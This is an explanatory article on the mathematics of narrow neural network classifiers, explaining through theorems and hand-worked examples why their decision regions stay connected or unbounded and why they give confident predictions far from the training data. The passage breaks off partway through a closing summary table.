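# Narrow neural networks and confident predictions away from the training data

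## Classifiers, confidence and network width

A neural network classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Such networks read handwriting, recognise road signs and help doctors with diagnosis. They are usually accurate on inputs that resemble their training examples. But they also return probabilities for every other input, including random static and pictures of things not on the list, and they often give one class a probability close to 1 for these inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, treat low confidence on such inputs as a minimal requirement for any classifier, because a system can then refer the case to a second sensor or a human doctor.

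One explanation for these confident errors involves a network's width, the number of units in a layer. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that certain networks no wider than their input must assign each class a single connected region of inputs, even when the true class occupies several separate regions.

### From pixels to logits

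The widely used MNIST collection, for example, contains grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels high and 28 wide. Each of an image's 784 pixels has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the image is a list of 784 numbers, or a single point in a 784-dimensional space. The network's input dimension is therefore 784.

In a feedforward network the numbers pass through a series of layers in one direction. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe what a single unit, or neuron, does. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function called the activation function. The results from one layer are the inputs to the next. With x for the image, W for a layer's table of weights, b for its biases and σ for the activation function, a network with two hidden layers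 computes

h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁)

h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂)

z = W₃h₂ + b₃

The hidden layers are h₁ and h₂. The output layer has one unit per class and no activation function, and its outputs z are called logits. A digit classifier has ten logits, and it labels an image with the digit whose logit is largest. Training adjusts the parameters (the weights and biases) until the correct digit's logit is largest for as many training images as possible.

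Without activation functions, any number of layers would collapse into one weighted sum plus a constant. A popular choice is the ReLU, max(0, t), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The leaky ReLU is max(t, αt) for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1 it turns −3 into −0.3 and −7 into −0.7, where the ReLU turns both into 0. The leaky ReLU's output therefore always determines its input, unlike the ReLU's. The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues depends on this property.

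ReLU and leaky ReLU can each be written in terms of the other, as Petersen and Zech ask readers to show in an exercise, but this takes extra units. A leaky ReLU equals ReLU(t) − α·ReLU(−t), which uses two ReLU units instead of one. A theorem about leaky ReLU networks of a given width therefore does not carry over to ReLU networks of the same width.

### Softmax and confidence

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For m classes with logits z₁ to zₘ, the probability of class k is

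pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Multiplying the original logits by ten, to 20, 10 and 0, does not change the predicted label but raises its probability to more than 0.9999.

A classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The probabilities share a denominator, which is the sum of all the numerators, so they add up to 1 for any input. A digit classifier given a picture of a shoe still divides a total of 1 among the ten digits, so at least one digit gets 0.1 or more. The classifier has no output for "none of these". The closest it can come is to give every digit 0.1, which requires all ten logits to be equal.

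Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a digit classifier to have low confidence on a picture of a shoe. The usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, adds up −log p for the correct class over the training images, none of which are shoes. The logits for a shoe are a by-product of fitting the digits. A confidence of 0.98 for "7" means only that 7 scored far higher than the other nine digits, and the image need not look like a digit at all. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects similar warnings from earlier work, including Gal and Ghahramani's complaint in 2016 that people often misread softmax output as the model's confidence. The term "confidence" is nevertheless too well established to drop. A network can also be well calibrated on digits and still be confident about a shoe, because calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the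 share of correct answers, is an average over a particular distribution of inputs.

### Decision regions and the data manifold

Nguyen and colleagues define the decision region of a class as the set of all inputs for which that class has the largest logit. Apart from ties, every point of the 784-dimensional space belongs to one region. A region is connected if a continuous path within it can join any two of its points, and unbounded if no finite box can contain it. Real images all fit in a box because their brightness values range from 0 to 1, but the network's formula also accepts values outside that range, such as 50. Since the infinite space is divided into a finite number of regions, at least one of them must be unbounded.

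Suppose a network sorts digits into even and odd. Its even class contains 2s and 4s, which look very different. Fading a 2 slowly to black and then fading in a 4 produces a continuous series of images, and those in the middle show no digit. If the network labels the whole series "even", the series is a path from the 2 to the 4 within the even region. If the label switches to "odd" partway, another path may still connect them. The region is disconnected only if some pair of even images has no path between them that stays inside it. So whether a region is connected depends largely on how the network labels images that nobody would put in a training set.

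There are a great many such images. Setting each of the 784 pixels at random produces static, and a person could repeat this for a lifetime without producing a 7. The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) sets out the hypothesis in detail. The survey's simplest example is a set of points on a cylinder. Each point has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the cylinder. For digits, the corresponding numbers might be something like slant, size and thickness of stroke.

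Estimates of how many numbers are needed to describe a handwritten digit vary with the method. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites earlier work that estimates between 7 and 13 for MNIST, and other work that estimates 9. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so even the highest estimate leaves 771 directions in which an image can change and leave the data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call the number of such directions the codimension and argue that it is a key source of classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples.

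An off-manifold input is one that does not lie on the data manifold. Some are very close to it, such as a photographed 7 with a little noise added. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define a tube containing all the points within a distance ε of the manifold. The manifold may have ten dimensions, but the tube around it has the full 784, so a training set that covers the manifold densely can still leave nearly all of the tube uncovered. Other inputs, such as static, a shoe, or an image with every brightness multiplied by 1,000, are far from the manifold. The greatest possible distance between two real images, from all black to all white, is 28 (the square root of 784), whereas changing every pixel by 0.03 moves an image by only 0.84.

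An error means something different for the noisy 7 than for static. People still see the noisy 7 as a 7, so the label "3" is wrong. Static has no correct label, so the error is high confidence in any label. Petersen and Zech include this difference in their definitions by giving the ideal classifier, which stands for human judgement, an extra label for irrelevant input that the trained classifier lacks. Hein and colleagues also treat small malicious changes as a "related but different problem" to confidence far from the data.

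### Narrow networks and small networks

The width of a network is the number of units in its largest hidden layer. A network is narrow if its width is at most the number of input dimensions, which is 784 for MNIST images, regardless of its depth or number of parameters. A network of width 200 is therefore narrow for MNIST images, but it far exceeds the limit of 2 for points in a plane.

Being narrow is different from being under-parameterised, which means having too few parameters to fit the training data or the true class boundaries. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 784 units on two classes of 2,000 images each. This network is narrow, though only just, and has 617,010 parameters, more than 150 for every training image. It made no errors on the training set. In another experiment, they gave points in a plane to a network with three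 hidden units and two outputs. That network has only 17 parameters, but it is wide because it has more hidden units than inputs.

Hernández and Zuazua (2024) showed in *Constructive Universal Approximation and Finite Sample Memorization by Narrow Deep ReLU Networks* that a ReLU network only two units wide can reproduce the labels of any N distinct points in M classes, given 2N + 4M − 1 layers. For 4,000 images in two classes, that comes to 8,007 layers and 33,588 parameters. Their construction first projects every image to a different point on a line. Later layers merge the points that share a label, which requires an activation function that is flat over some range of negative values, such as the ReLU but not the leaky ReLU. The last layers put the merged points in order and map each to its label. Nobody would train such a network, but it shows that a narrow network can still have enough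 capacity to fit data.

*Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that a ReLU network can fit N points once its width times its depth reaches roughly the square root of N, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for a fixed input dimension and points that are not extremely close together. A network with half the width can therefore still fit the data if it is twice as deep.

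All of this concerns a finite list of points, but the shape of a decision region also depends on everything between them. At least among the networks that the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues covers, a narrow network can label every training image correctly and still have a decision region of the wrong shape, and adding layers of the same width will not correct the shape.

### Adversarial examples

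Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that they could make an image classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that the wrong answers came with high confidence. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network mislabels it while a person sees no relevant change. Petersen and Zech also require that the network classified the original correctly. Under this definition, static that a network labels confidently is not an adversarial example, because static has no correct label.

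Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small, deliberate changes to an image can flip a network's label mainly because the network adds up many small contributions. A classifier with no hidden layer shows the effect. Suppose it multiplies each of 784 grey pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and answers "7" if the total is positive. If an image scores 2, darkening every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and brightening the rest by the same amount lowers the score by 0.003 per pixel, or about 2.35 in total, which flips the label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.1, so ordinary noise does much less harm than deliberately chosen changes.

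Most such examples seem to lie off the manifold, though researchers have disagreed. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites several studies that place them there, one of which counts any on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell mention an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. However, its data lay on two nested 499-dimensional spheres in a 500-dimensional space. That leaves only one direction off the manifold, compared with about 770 for digits, so the result is weak evidence about images.

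An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the labels or confidences. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks on image classifiers also work, often with fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST classes all of these as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes the input to a trained network but not its training data or weights.

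The size of the change is usually limited too. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's version, the attacker picks any point on the data manifold and may move it by at most ε, which keeps the result inside the tube. An attacker who exploits a join between two parts of a class instead looks for a high-confidence path, a continuous series of inputs that the network gives the same label with high confidence. The path may run a long way from its starting point. It is most useful to the attacker where it passes close to real images of another class, because the inputs there are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense.

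Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their theorem and experiments that networks which are too narrow produce high-confidence paths of this kind, and they recommended at least one layer wider than the input. But the 784-weight classifier above fails without any such join, since each of its two regions is one side of a flat boundary. Hein and colleagues also proved, with no condition on width, that ReLU networks become almost certain of some class far from the data. It is therefore unclear whether narrowness causes confident error off the data manifold or only adds one form of error to those that wide networks make anyway.

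## A network with two hidden units: why its class regions join up

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. It still shows both problems, joining two parts of a class and giving high confidence far from any data. The example below is invented.

The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a plane. Red examples fill a rectangle in which x₁ runs from −1 to 1. Blue examples fill two rectangles, one on either side, with x₁ between −3 and −2 in one and between 2 and 3 in the other. In all three rectangles x₂ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Blue is therefore a class in two separate parts, like the 2s and 4s among the even digits. The network is

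h₁ = s(x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 1)

h₂ = s(−x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 1)

blue logit = 20(h₁ + h₂)

red logit = 0

where s is the leaky ReLU with slope 0.1. The unit h₁ is large on the right and h₂ is large on the left, so their sum is large on both sides and small in the middle.

At (0, 0), the centre of the red data, both brackets equal −1. Then h₁ and h₂ are both −0.1 and the blue logit is −4, so the network predicts red with a confidence of about 0.98. At (2, 0), on the edge of the blue data, the brackets equal 1 and −3. Then h₁ = 1, h₂ = −0.3 and the blue logit is 14, so the network predicts blue with a confidence above 0.999999. The network labels all three rectangles correctly, because the blue logit is at most −2.9 on the red data and at least 12.9 on the blue data.

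The point (0, 20) lies far above the red rectangle and far from any data. Both brackets equal 1 there, so the blue logit is 40. The weight of 0.1 on x₂ makes almost no difference on the data, but at x₂ = 20 it determines the label.

The red region is a wedge with its tip at (0, 10). Below the tip it contains the points with |x₁| < (11/9)(1 − 0.1x₂), so it keeps widening as x₂ decreases. The blue region is everything outside the wedge, including the area above the tip. A path from one blue rectangle to the other can therefore go up from (−2, 0) to (−2, 20), across to (2, 20) and down to (2, 0). The blue logit is 14 + 2.2x₂ on the two vertical stretches, where its minimum is 14, and at least 40 on the horizontal stretch. The gap between the logits is therefore at least 14 along the whole path, which makes the network at least 99.9999% confident in blue.

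### Adding a third unit

One more hidden unit is enough to cut this path. Let h₃ = s(x₂), and change the blue logit to 20(h₁ + h₂ − 0.2h₃). The new term cancels the growth of h₁ + h₂ in the upward direction. On the line x₁ = 0, the blue logit is −4 wherever x₂ is negative, falls steadily to −40 as x₂ rises from 0 to 10, and stays at −40 beyond that. The whole line is now red and splits the blue region in two, with one part around each blue rectangle. The network still classifies all the training data correctly.

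| Input | Two units: blue logit | Label | Three units: blue logit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −4 | red | −4 | red |
| (2, 0) | 14 | blue | 14 | blue |
| (0, 20) | 40 | blue | −40 | red |
| (0, 1000) | 3,960 | blue | −40 | red |
| (100, 0) | 1,778 | blue | 1,778 | blue |

Adding the third unit removed the path, but the last two rows show that the wider network still makes confident predictions far from the data. The point (0, 1000) is about as far from red data as from blue, yet the wider network assigns it to red with a probability that differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The point (100, 0) is nearly a hundred units from the nearest example of either class, and both networks assign it to blue with a probability of almost 1. In many directions, confidence grows with distance from the data.

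In principle, a width of one more than the input dimension is always enough to separate classes. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) proves that for any number of closed, bounded classes in d-dimensional space that do not touch each other, there is a ReLU network of width d + 1 whose single output is as close as desired to 1 on the first class, 2 on the second, and so on. This holds even if the classes are linked like the rings of a chain. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

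### The connectedness theorem

The join in the two-unit network is not due to an unlucky choice of weights. Nguyen and colleagues proved that a feedforward network gives every class a connected decision region if it meets three conditions:

- No layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, which means that it loses no more dimensions than its shape requires.
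- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing, and takes every real number as a value.

The leaky ReLU meets the last condition and the ReLU does not, because it never goes below zero.

The proof starts at the logits and works back to the input. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. One class beats another where its logit is larger, and the points where this happens form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A class wins where it beats every other class, so its winning set in the last hidden layer is an overlap of half-spaces. This overlap is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It is also open, meaning that all points close enough to a point in the set are also in the set. In the two-unit network, the winning set for blue is the half-plane h₁ + h₂ > 0.

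The next step is to invert the activation function. A continuous, strictly increasing function that takes every real value has a continuous inverse defined on all real numbers. For the leaky ReLU with slope 0.1, the inverse leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by ten. Applying the inverse to each coordinate turns any continuous path in the winning set into another continuous path, so the set stays connected. It also stays open, but it may not stay convex, because straight lines can become bent.

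Next, the layer's weights and biases compute u = Wx + b, where W has no more rows than columns because the layer is no wider than the one before. Full rank then means that every u comes from at least one x. If W is square, there is exactly one such x, and it changes continuously with u, so a path of u's gives a path of x's. If W has fewer rows than columns, each u comes from many x's, which differ only in directions that don't affect Wx. A path of u's still gives a continuous path of x's, starting from any x that maps to the first u. This path may end at a different x from the intended one, but a straight line can join the two without changing u or any later layer. So the set of x's is again connected and open.

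Repeating these two steps layer by layer leads back to the input, where the set is the decision region itself.

The two-unit network gives a numerical example of these steps. The inputs (−2, 0) and (2, 0) give the hidden values (−0.3, 1) and (1, −0.3). On the straight line between these, h₁ + h₂ is always 0.7. Undoing the leaky ReLU and the weights turns that line into a path with two bends, which runs from (−2, 0) to (−0.35, 13.5), then to (0.35, 13.5), and then to (2, 0). The blue logit is 14 at every point on this path. Anyone who has the network's weights can therefore use the proof to find such a path.

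Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, give an alternative proof that also begins in the last hidden layer. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they state the rank condition for all the weight matrices, including the one that produces the logits. But a proof that begins in the last hidden layer doesn't need to invert that final matrix, so the output layer can have any rank and any number of classes. The worked example relies on this, because its red logit has no weights.

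### From labels to confidence

The theorem in Nguyen and colleagues' paper concerns the network's predicted labels, not its confidence in them. It therefore allows a path of inputs all labelled "blue" to include some labelled with a confidence of only 0.51, and a system that rejects doubtful inputs would break the path there. A short extension of the proof, which is not in the paper, rules this out.

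Let pⱼ be the softmax probability of class j. Dividing the softmax formula through by its numerator gives

1/pⱼ = exp(z₁ − zⱼ) + exp(z₂ − zⱼ) + … + exp(zₘ − zⱼ)

The probability exceeds a threshold p exactly where the right-hand side is less than 1/p. Each difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values plus a constant. The exponential of such an expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. The points where a convex function stays below a fixed value form a convex set, and here that set is also open. The earlier proof used only these two properties of the winning set, so its remaining steps apply here too. They show that the set of inputs to which the network gives class j a probability above p is connected, for every p.

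With two classes, the convex set has a flat boundary, and raising the confidence threshold only shifts that boundary. In the two-unit network, a blue confidence above 0.99 requires a blue logit above 4.6, or h₁ + h₂ > 0.23, which is again a half-plane. With three or more classes, the boundary is curved but still bulges outwards.

The argument also gives a lower bound on the confidence along the path. On a straight line, a convex function is never larger than the larger of its values at the two ends. So along the path that the proof constructs, the confidence in class j never falls below that of the less confident endpoint. If a network meets the three conditions and assigns two images of even digits to the class "even" with confidence 0.999 each, then a path of inputs joins the two images, and the network is at least 0.999 confident in "even" all along it. Rejecting inputs with confidence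 below 0.99 would not remove any of this path, and a threshold high enough to remove part of it would also reject at least one of the two images.

### Networks of uneven width

The abstract of Nguyen and colleagues' paper describes networks in which "no layer has more hidden units than the input dimension". This is the definition of a narrow network, but the theorem also requires that the widths never increase from one layer to the next. The abstract's condition is not enough on its own, as the paper shows with a counterexample of shape 2-1-2-2, which has two inputs, a hidden layer of one unit, another of two, and two outputs.

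A network of this shape with simple numbers has h = s(x₁) in its first hidden layer, and g₁ = s(h) and g₂ = s(−h) in its second. Let the blue logit be g₁ and the red logit 0.9 − g₂. Since g₁ + g₂ equals 0.9|h|, blue wins where |h| is greater than 1. Because of the leaky ReLU's smaller slope on the negative side, this means x₁ > 1 or x₁ < −10. The two parts of the blue region are on opposite sides of a red strip, and no path joins them. (Where Nguyen and colleagues describe the corresponding region in their example, they print "and" between two conditions that no point can satisfy together. The region is the union of the two.)

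The proof fails at the second hidden layer, whose weight matrix has two rows and one column. This matrix turns the single number h into the pair (h, −h), so the pairs it produces form a single line in the plane. The winning set is connected in the plane, but the line meets it in two separate pieces. A network with full-rank weights and leaky ReLUs can therefore be narrow throughout and still keep two parts of a class apart, but only if it narrows to a bottleneck and then widens again.

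### Weights that lose a dimension

A weight matrix that lacks full rank can create the same kind of bottleneck without any change in the number of units. In the two-unit network, the weights of the hidden layer are (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1). If the 0.1s become zeros, the two rows are multiples of each other, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the layer's output no longer depends on x₂. The network then predicts blue wherever |x₁| is greater than about 1.22, whatever the value of x₂. The red region is a vertical strip that separates the blue region into two disconnected parts. Nguyen and colleagues also give a low-rank example, in which the two logits are tied for |x₁| ≤ 1, so the strip in the middle belongs to neither class.

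A weight matrix hardly ever loses full rank by accident. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer, 2026) notes that the matrices without full rank form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing one. One could conclude that the rank condition is a technicality and that a network with non-increasing widths and leaky ReLUs will practically always have joined regions.

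This is true, but it can mislead, because the theorem doesn't limit how far away the join is. Suppose the weight on x₂ is a small number ε instead of 0.1. The matrix has full rank for any nonzero ε, so the theorem guarantees a join. On the line x₁ = 0, blue begins at a height of 1/ε, which is 10 in the original network, 1,000 if ε is 0.001, and a million if ε is 0.000001. As ε approaches zero, the matrix approaches one without full rank, and the join moves off to infinity.

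### Activation functions with a floor

Unlike the leaky ReLU, the ReLU is flat for negative inputs and never takes a negative value. Only the lack of negative values is an obstacle to the theorem. Beise and Dias Da Cruz prove it for any activation function that never decreases and takes every real value, even if the function has flat stretches. On a flat stretch, a whole interval of inputs gives the same output, so there is no inverse function to map a path back.

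Their proof instead divides the path into short steps. For each point where two steps meet, it uses any pre-activation value that the activation function maps to that point, and it joins successive values with straight lines. Because the function never decreases, each coordinate along a line maps to values between those at the line's two ends, so the line's image stays close to the original path. The set is open, so it contains some space around the path, and the new path stays inside if the steps are short enough.

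When values are missing, no such repair is available. Nguyen and colleagues have a counterexample for the ReLU, and Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, describe another with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. Multiplied out, their network computes y₁ = ReLU(x₁) and y₂ = ReLU(x₂), and then the score

½·ReLU(y₂ − y₁ + 2) − 2·ReLU(1 − y₁ − y₂) − ¼

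The sign of the score decides the label. (The paper prints the last constant as +¼, but with a plus sign the region it describes has only one part.) The score is −1.25 at (0, 0) and −0.25 at (3, 0), so both points belong to the negative class. On the vertical line x₁ = 1.2, which runs between them, the score is at least 0.15 everywhere. The negative region is therefore in two pieces, even though the widths never increase and both hidden weight matrices have full rank.

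The proof fails at the step from the second hidden layer back to the first. In the second hidden layer, the two points have the values (2, 1) and (0, 0), and the straight line between them lies entirely within the winning set. To produce the line's midpoint, (1, 0.5), the first hidden layer would have to output y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = −0.25, but a ReLU cannot output −0.25. A leaky ReLU would output it at some negative x₂, and the path would continue.

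Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the requirement that the activation function take every real value can be dropped. The ReLU example can be adapted to show that it can't be dropped for networks with more than one hidden layer, even if the function is strictly increasing. The softplus function log(1 + exp(t)) is strictly increasing but always positive. Its steeper version log(1 + exp(100t))/100 differs from the ReLU by less than 0.007 everywhere. Replacing every ReLU in the example with this version changes the score by less than 0.05. The score therefore stays positive on the line x₁ = 1.2 and negative at the two points, so the region is still in two pieces. The factors of 100 can be absorbed into the weights, which makes this an ordinary softplus network.

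With a single hidden layer the requirement is unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues prove a separate theorem for this case, which also covers functions such as the softplus and the S-shaped sigmoid. If each unit's possible outputs form an interval, the possible outputs of the whole layer form a box. Because a box is convex, its overlap with the winning set is also convex. The units can therefore produce every value along the straight line in the last hidden layer, and there is no earlier layer in which a value could be missing. A similar argument works for the ReLU: one can first raise every negative pre-activation value to zero, which changes no output, then move along the straight line, and finally lower the values again. A two-unit ReLU network with one hidden layer and full-rank weights therefore also has connected class regions, and a region can split into separate pieces only if there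 is a second hidden layer.

So the theorem in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* covers less than the title might suggest. It guarantees nothing about connectedness for deep ReLU networks. *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?* (2019) calls the theorem's class of activation functions fairly narrow and tries to extend it. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) cites the width results as holding only "under their respective architectural and activation assumptions".

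### Skip connections

The theorem also assumes that each layer's only input is the output of the layer before it. Residual networks, or ResNets, use skip connections to add a layer's input to its output. This can fold the input space, which no layer in the theorem can do, even with only one input and one unit. For example, with the leaky ReLU s of slope 0.1, the residual layer x − 2s(x) gives −x for positive x and 0.8x for negative x. Its output is highest at x = 0 and falls towards both ends of the number line. A single threshold on the output can therefore separate the middle of the line from both ends, so the class at the ends has a region in two parts.

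Kuehn and colleagues determine when a narrow ResNet with smooth activation functions can fold in this way. They multiply the skip connection by ε and the trainable part of the layer by δ. If the ratio δ/ε is small enough, the trainable part is too weak to reverse the direction of the skip connection. If it is large enough, the skip connection has little effect, and under their conditions on the weights the layer behaves like one in a plain feedforward network. Folds are possible only in between, a range that can include the standard setting in which both factors are 1. The limits of this range depend on the size of the weights, so they can differ between ResNets of identical shape.

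### Networks that learned their weights

The worked examples show what certain weights do, but training might never reach those weights. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained networks with one hidden layer on points in a plane, where the blue class lay in separate parts. With two hidden units, the blue region was connected, as the theorem requires. With three units, and with larger numbers, training produced disconnected regions.

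Kuehn and colleagues trained networks with two units per layer on a cluster of points surrounded by a ring of points of another class, which these networks cannot separate. However many layers the network had, training produced what they call a tunnel, a thin strip of the inner class that cuts through the ring and runs out to the edge of the picture. The networks misclassified some ring points that lay in the tunnel. A ResNet of width two with the usual starting weights typically had no tunnel, but a tunnel appeared when the researchers scaled the starting weights down towards zero. This agrees with their analysis, because small weights weaken the trainable part of each layer.

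The tunnel lowers accuracy because any path out must cross the ring. In the worked example, the space above the red and blue rectangles is empty, so the network can put its join there and still label every example correctly. Real data seem to be more like the rectangles. Beise and colleagues trained fully connected networks, mostly with ReLUs, on MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures and handwritten letters. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images at widths far below the input dimension. They may have put their joins where there were no training images to misclassify.

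### Paths that leave the range of valid inputs

The theorem covers all of input space, but most real inputs have limits, as pixel brightness does. If a path between two images goes beyond those limits, no camera could record the inputs on that part of the path, and a simple range check would detect them.

Beise and colleagues show that restricting the inputs to a box can undo the theorem's conclusion. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of two ReLUs. After multiplying out, its score is

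½·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − 1) − ¼

Inside the square, the score is negative in two small triangles, one in the bottom left corner, where x₁ + x₂ is less than −1.5, and one in the top left corner, above the line from (−1, 1/6) to (−0.5, 1). The positive class separates them, meeting the left edge of the square from x₂ = −0.5 to x₂ = 1/6, so the negative region is disconnected within the square. But the positive class narrows to a point at (−1.25, −0.25), a quarter of a unit outside the square, and the two negative parts meet just beyond it. The negative region is therefore connected over the whole plane, as it must be for one hidden layer with full-rank weights. Beise and colleagues note that the example is easy to adapt to the leaky ReLU, so having the right activation function does not help.

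The two-unit network from the beginning does the same. Suppose valid inputs have x₂ between −5 and 5, which is a generous range because the data stay within 0.5 of zero. The tip of the red wedge is at x₂ = 10, so the line x₁ = 0 is red throughout the valid range. At (0, 5), the valid point closest to the tip, the blue logit is −2 and red still has a confidence of 0.88. The blue region therefore has two separate parts within the valid range. Every blue path between them has to pass above the tip, and one that keeps the full logit gap of 14 must cross x₁ = 0 at x₂ = 13.5 or higher.

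An attacker who can submit only valid inputs cannot use this path, even with complete knowledge of the weights. If the limit on x₂ were 15 instead of 5, the attacker could use it against the same network. The theorem applies equally to both cases because its conditions don't include input limits. A related theorem by Beise and colleagues, which also covers deep ReLU networks, shows that every separate part of a region in a narrow network is unbounded, so each part reaches the edge of any box around the data. The parts may not meet inside the box, however, and Nguyen and colleagues therefore had to look for usable paths between digit images by experiment.

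## Nested spheres and linked rings: shapes a narrow network cannot separate

In the previous section, a narrow network could join the two blue rectangles through empty space. There is no such space when one class surrounds another. Suppose red points fill a disc in the plane and blue points fill a ring around it. A network labels them all correctly only if its red region around the disc stays inside the ring. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks with two inputs and at most two units per layer cannot produce such an enclosed region, however many layers they have.

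Beise and colleagues prove that, for any number of inputs, a network no wider than its input has decision regions whose components (separate parts) are all unbounded. The theorem holds for the ReLU and for any continuous activation function that always rises or always falls. Unlike the connectedness theorem, it doesn't require full-rank weights or widths that never increase. Its conclusion is weaker, though, because a region may have several parts as long as each one extends to infinity. The blue region of the 2-1-2-2 network in the previous section is an example.

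### Why the region cannot close

The proof starts in the last hidden layer, where the winning set of a class is an overlap of half-spaces. In the plane, two half-planes overlap in a wedge or a strip, and enclosing a triangle takes three. In d dimensions, d half-spaces are too few to enclose a bounded region. If their boundaries meet in a single corner, a point inside the overlap can move directly away from that corner forever without leaving, because it moves away from every boundary. If the boundaries do not meet in a single corner, some direction is parallel to all of them, and a point moving in that direction never crosses a boundary.

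Each rival class contributes one half-space, so the number of classes matters too. Beise and colleagues therefore count the output layer as part of the width. Without this condition, a network with two inputs, no hidden layer and four classes would be a counterexample to the theorem. If its logits are 0, −x₁ − 1, −x₂ − 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1, the first class wins only inside the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). With 784 pixels and ten digit classes, the output layer easily meets the condition.

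Suppose that every hidden layer has exactly d units, the weight matrices are invertible and the activation function is strictly increasing. Different inputs then produce different values in the last hidden layer. If some part C of a decision region were bounded, its hidden values would be bounded too, so an endless line within the winning set that starts at one of them would have to leave them at some point y. This point would come from an input on the edge of C. But because y is still in the winning set, that input and all inputs close to it would have the same label as C, so it could not be on the edge. C is therefore unbounded. The activation function does not have to take every real value, because the proof does not use any input that produces a value beyond y. For layers with fewer units or without full rank, Beise and colleagues add units with zero weights and then change the weights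 very slightly to make the matrices invertible.

The ReLU can give different inputs the same value, but this only creates another path out. If all units are positive throughout C, the network is an invertible linear map there (apart from the biases), and the argument works as before. Otherwise, there is a first layer where some input in C gives a unit a value of zero or less before the ReLU. Lowering this value further doesn't affect later layers. Because the earlier layers are linear on C, moving the input along a straight line lowers the value without changing the layer's other units, so the label stays the same along the whole line.

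With two classes, the theorem also applies to confidence. The network's confidence in red exceeds a given threshold when the red logit exceeds the blue one by a certain amount. Subtracting this amount from the red logit's bias gives another narrow network, so the set of inputs above the threshold also has only unbounded parts. The part containing the most confidently red point of the disc must cross the blue ring, so the network labels some point in the ring red at least as confidently as any point in the disc. Adding layers can make the red path through the ring thinner but not less confident.

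### Three versions of the limit

*Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) studies level sets instead of regions. A level set contains all inputs for which a network with one output produces a given value, so the boundary between two classes is a level set. Johnson proves that a network with at least two inputs and no layer wider than the input cannot approximate any function that has a level set with a bounded part. The result holds for activation functions that are uniformly continuous and a limit of one-to-one functions, so they may have flat stretches but never change direction.

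Hanin and Sellke (2017) show in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* that a ReLU network with d inputs and one output needs a width of exactly d + 1 to approximate every continuous function on a cube. Width d fails, for example, on the squared distance from the cube's centre, whose level sets are spheres. At width d + 1, d units in each layer of their construction carry the input forward unchanged. The extra unit builds up the output by repeatedly taking the larger or smaller of its current value and a new linear function of the input. The number of layers grows exponentially with d, so this construction could not be built for 784-pixel images.

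| Result | What is impossible at width d | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Beise and colleagues | A decision region with a bounded part | Strictly monotonic, or ReLU |
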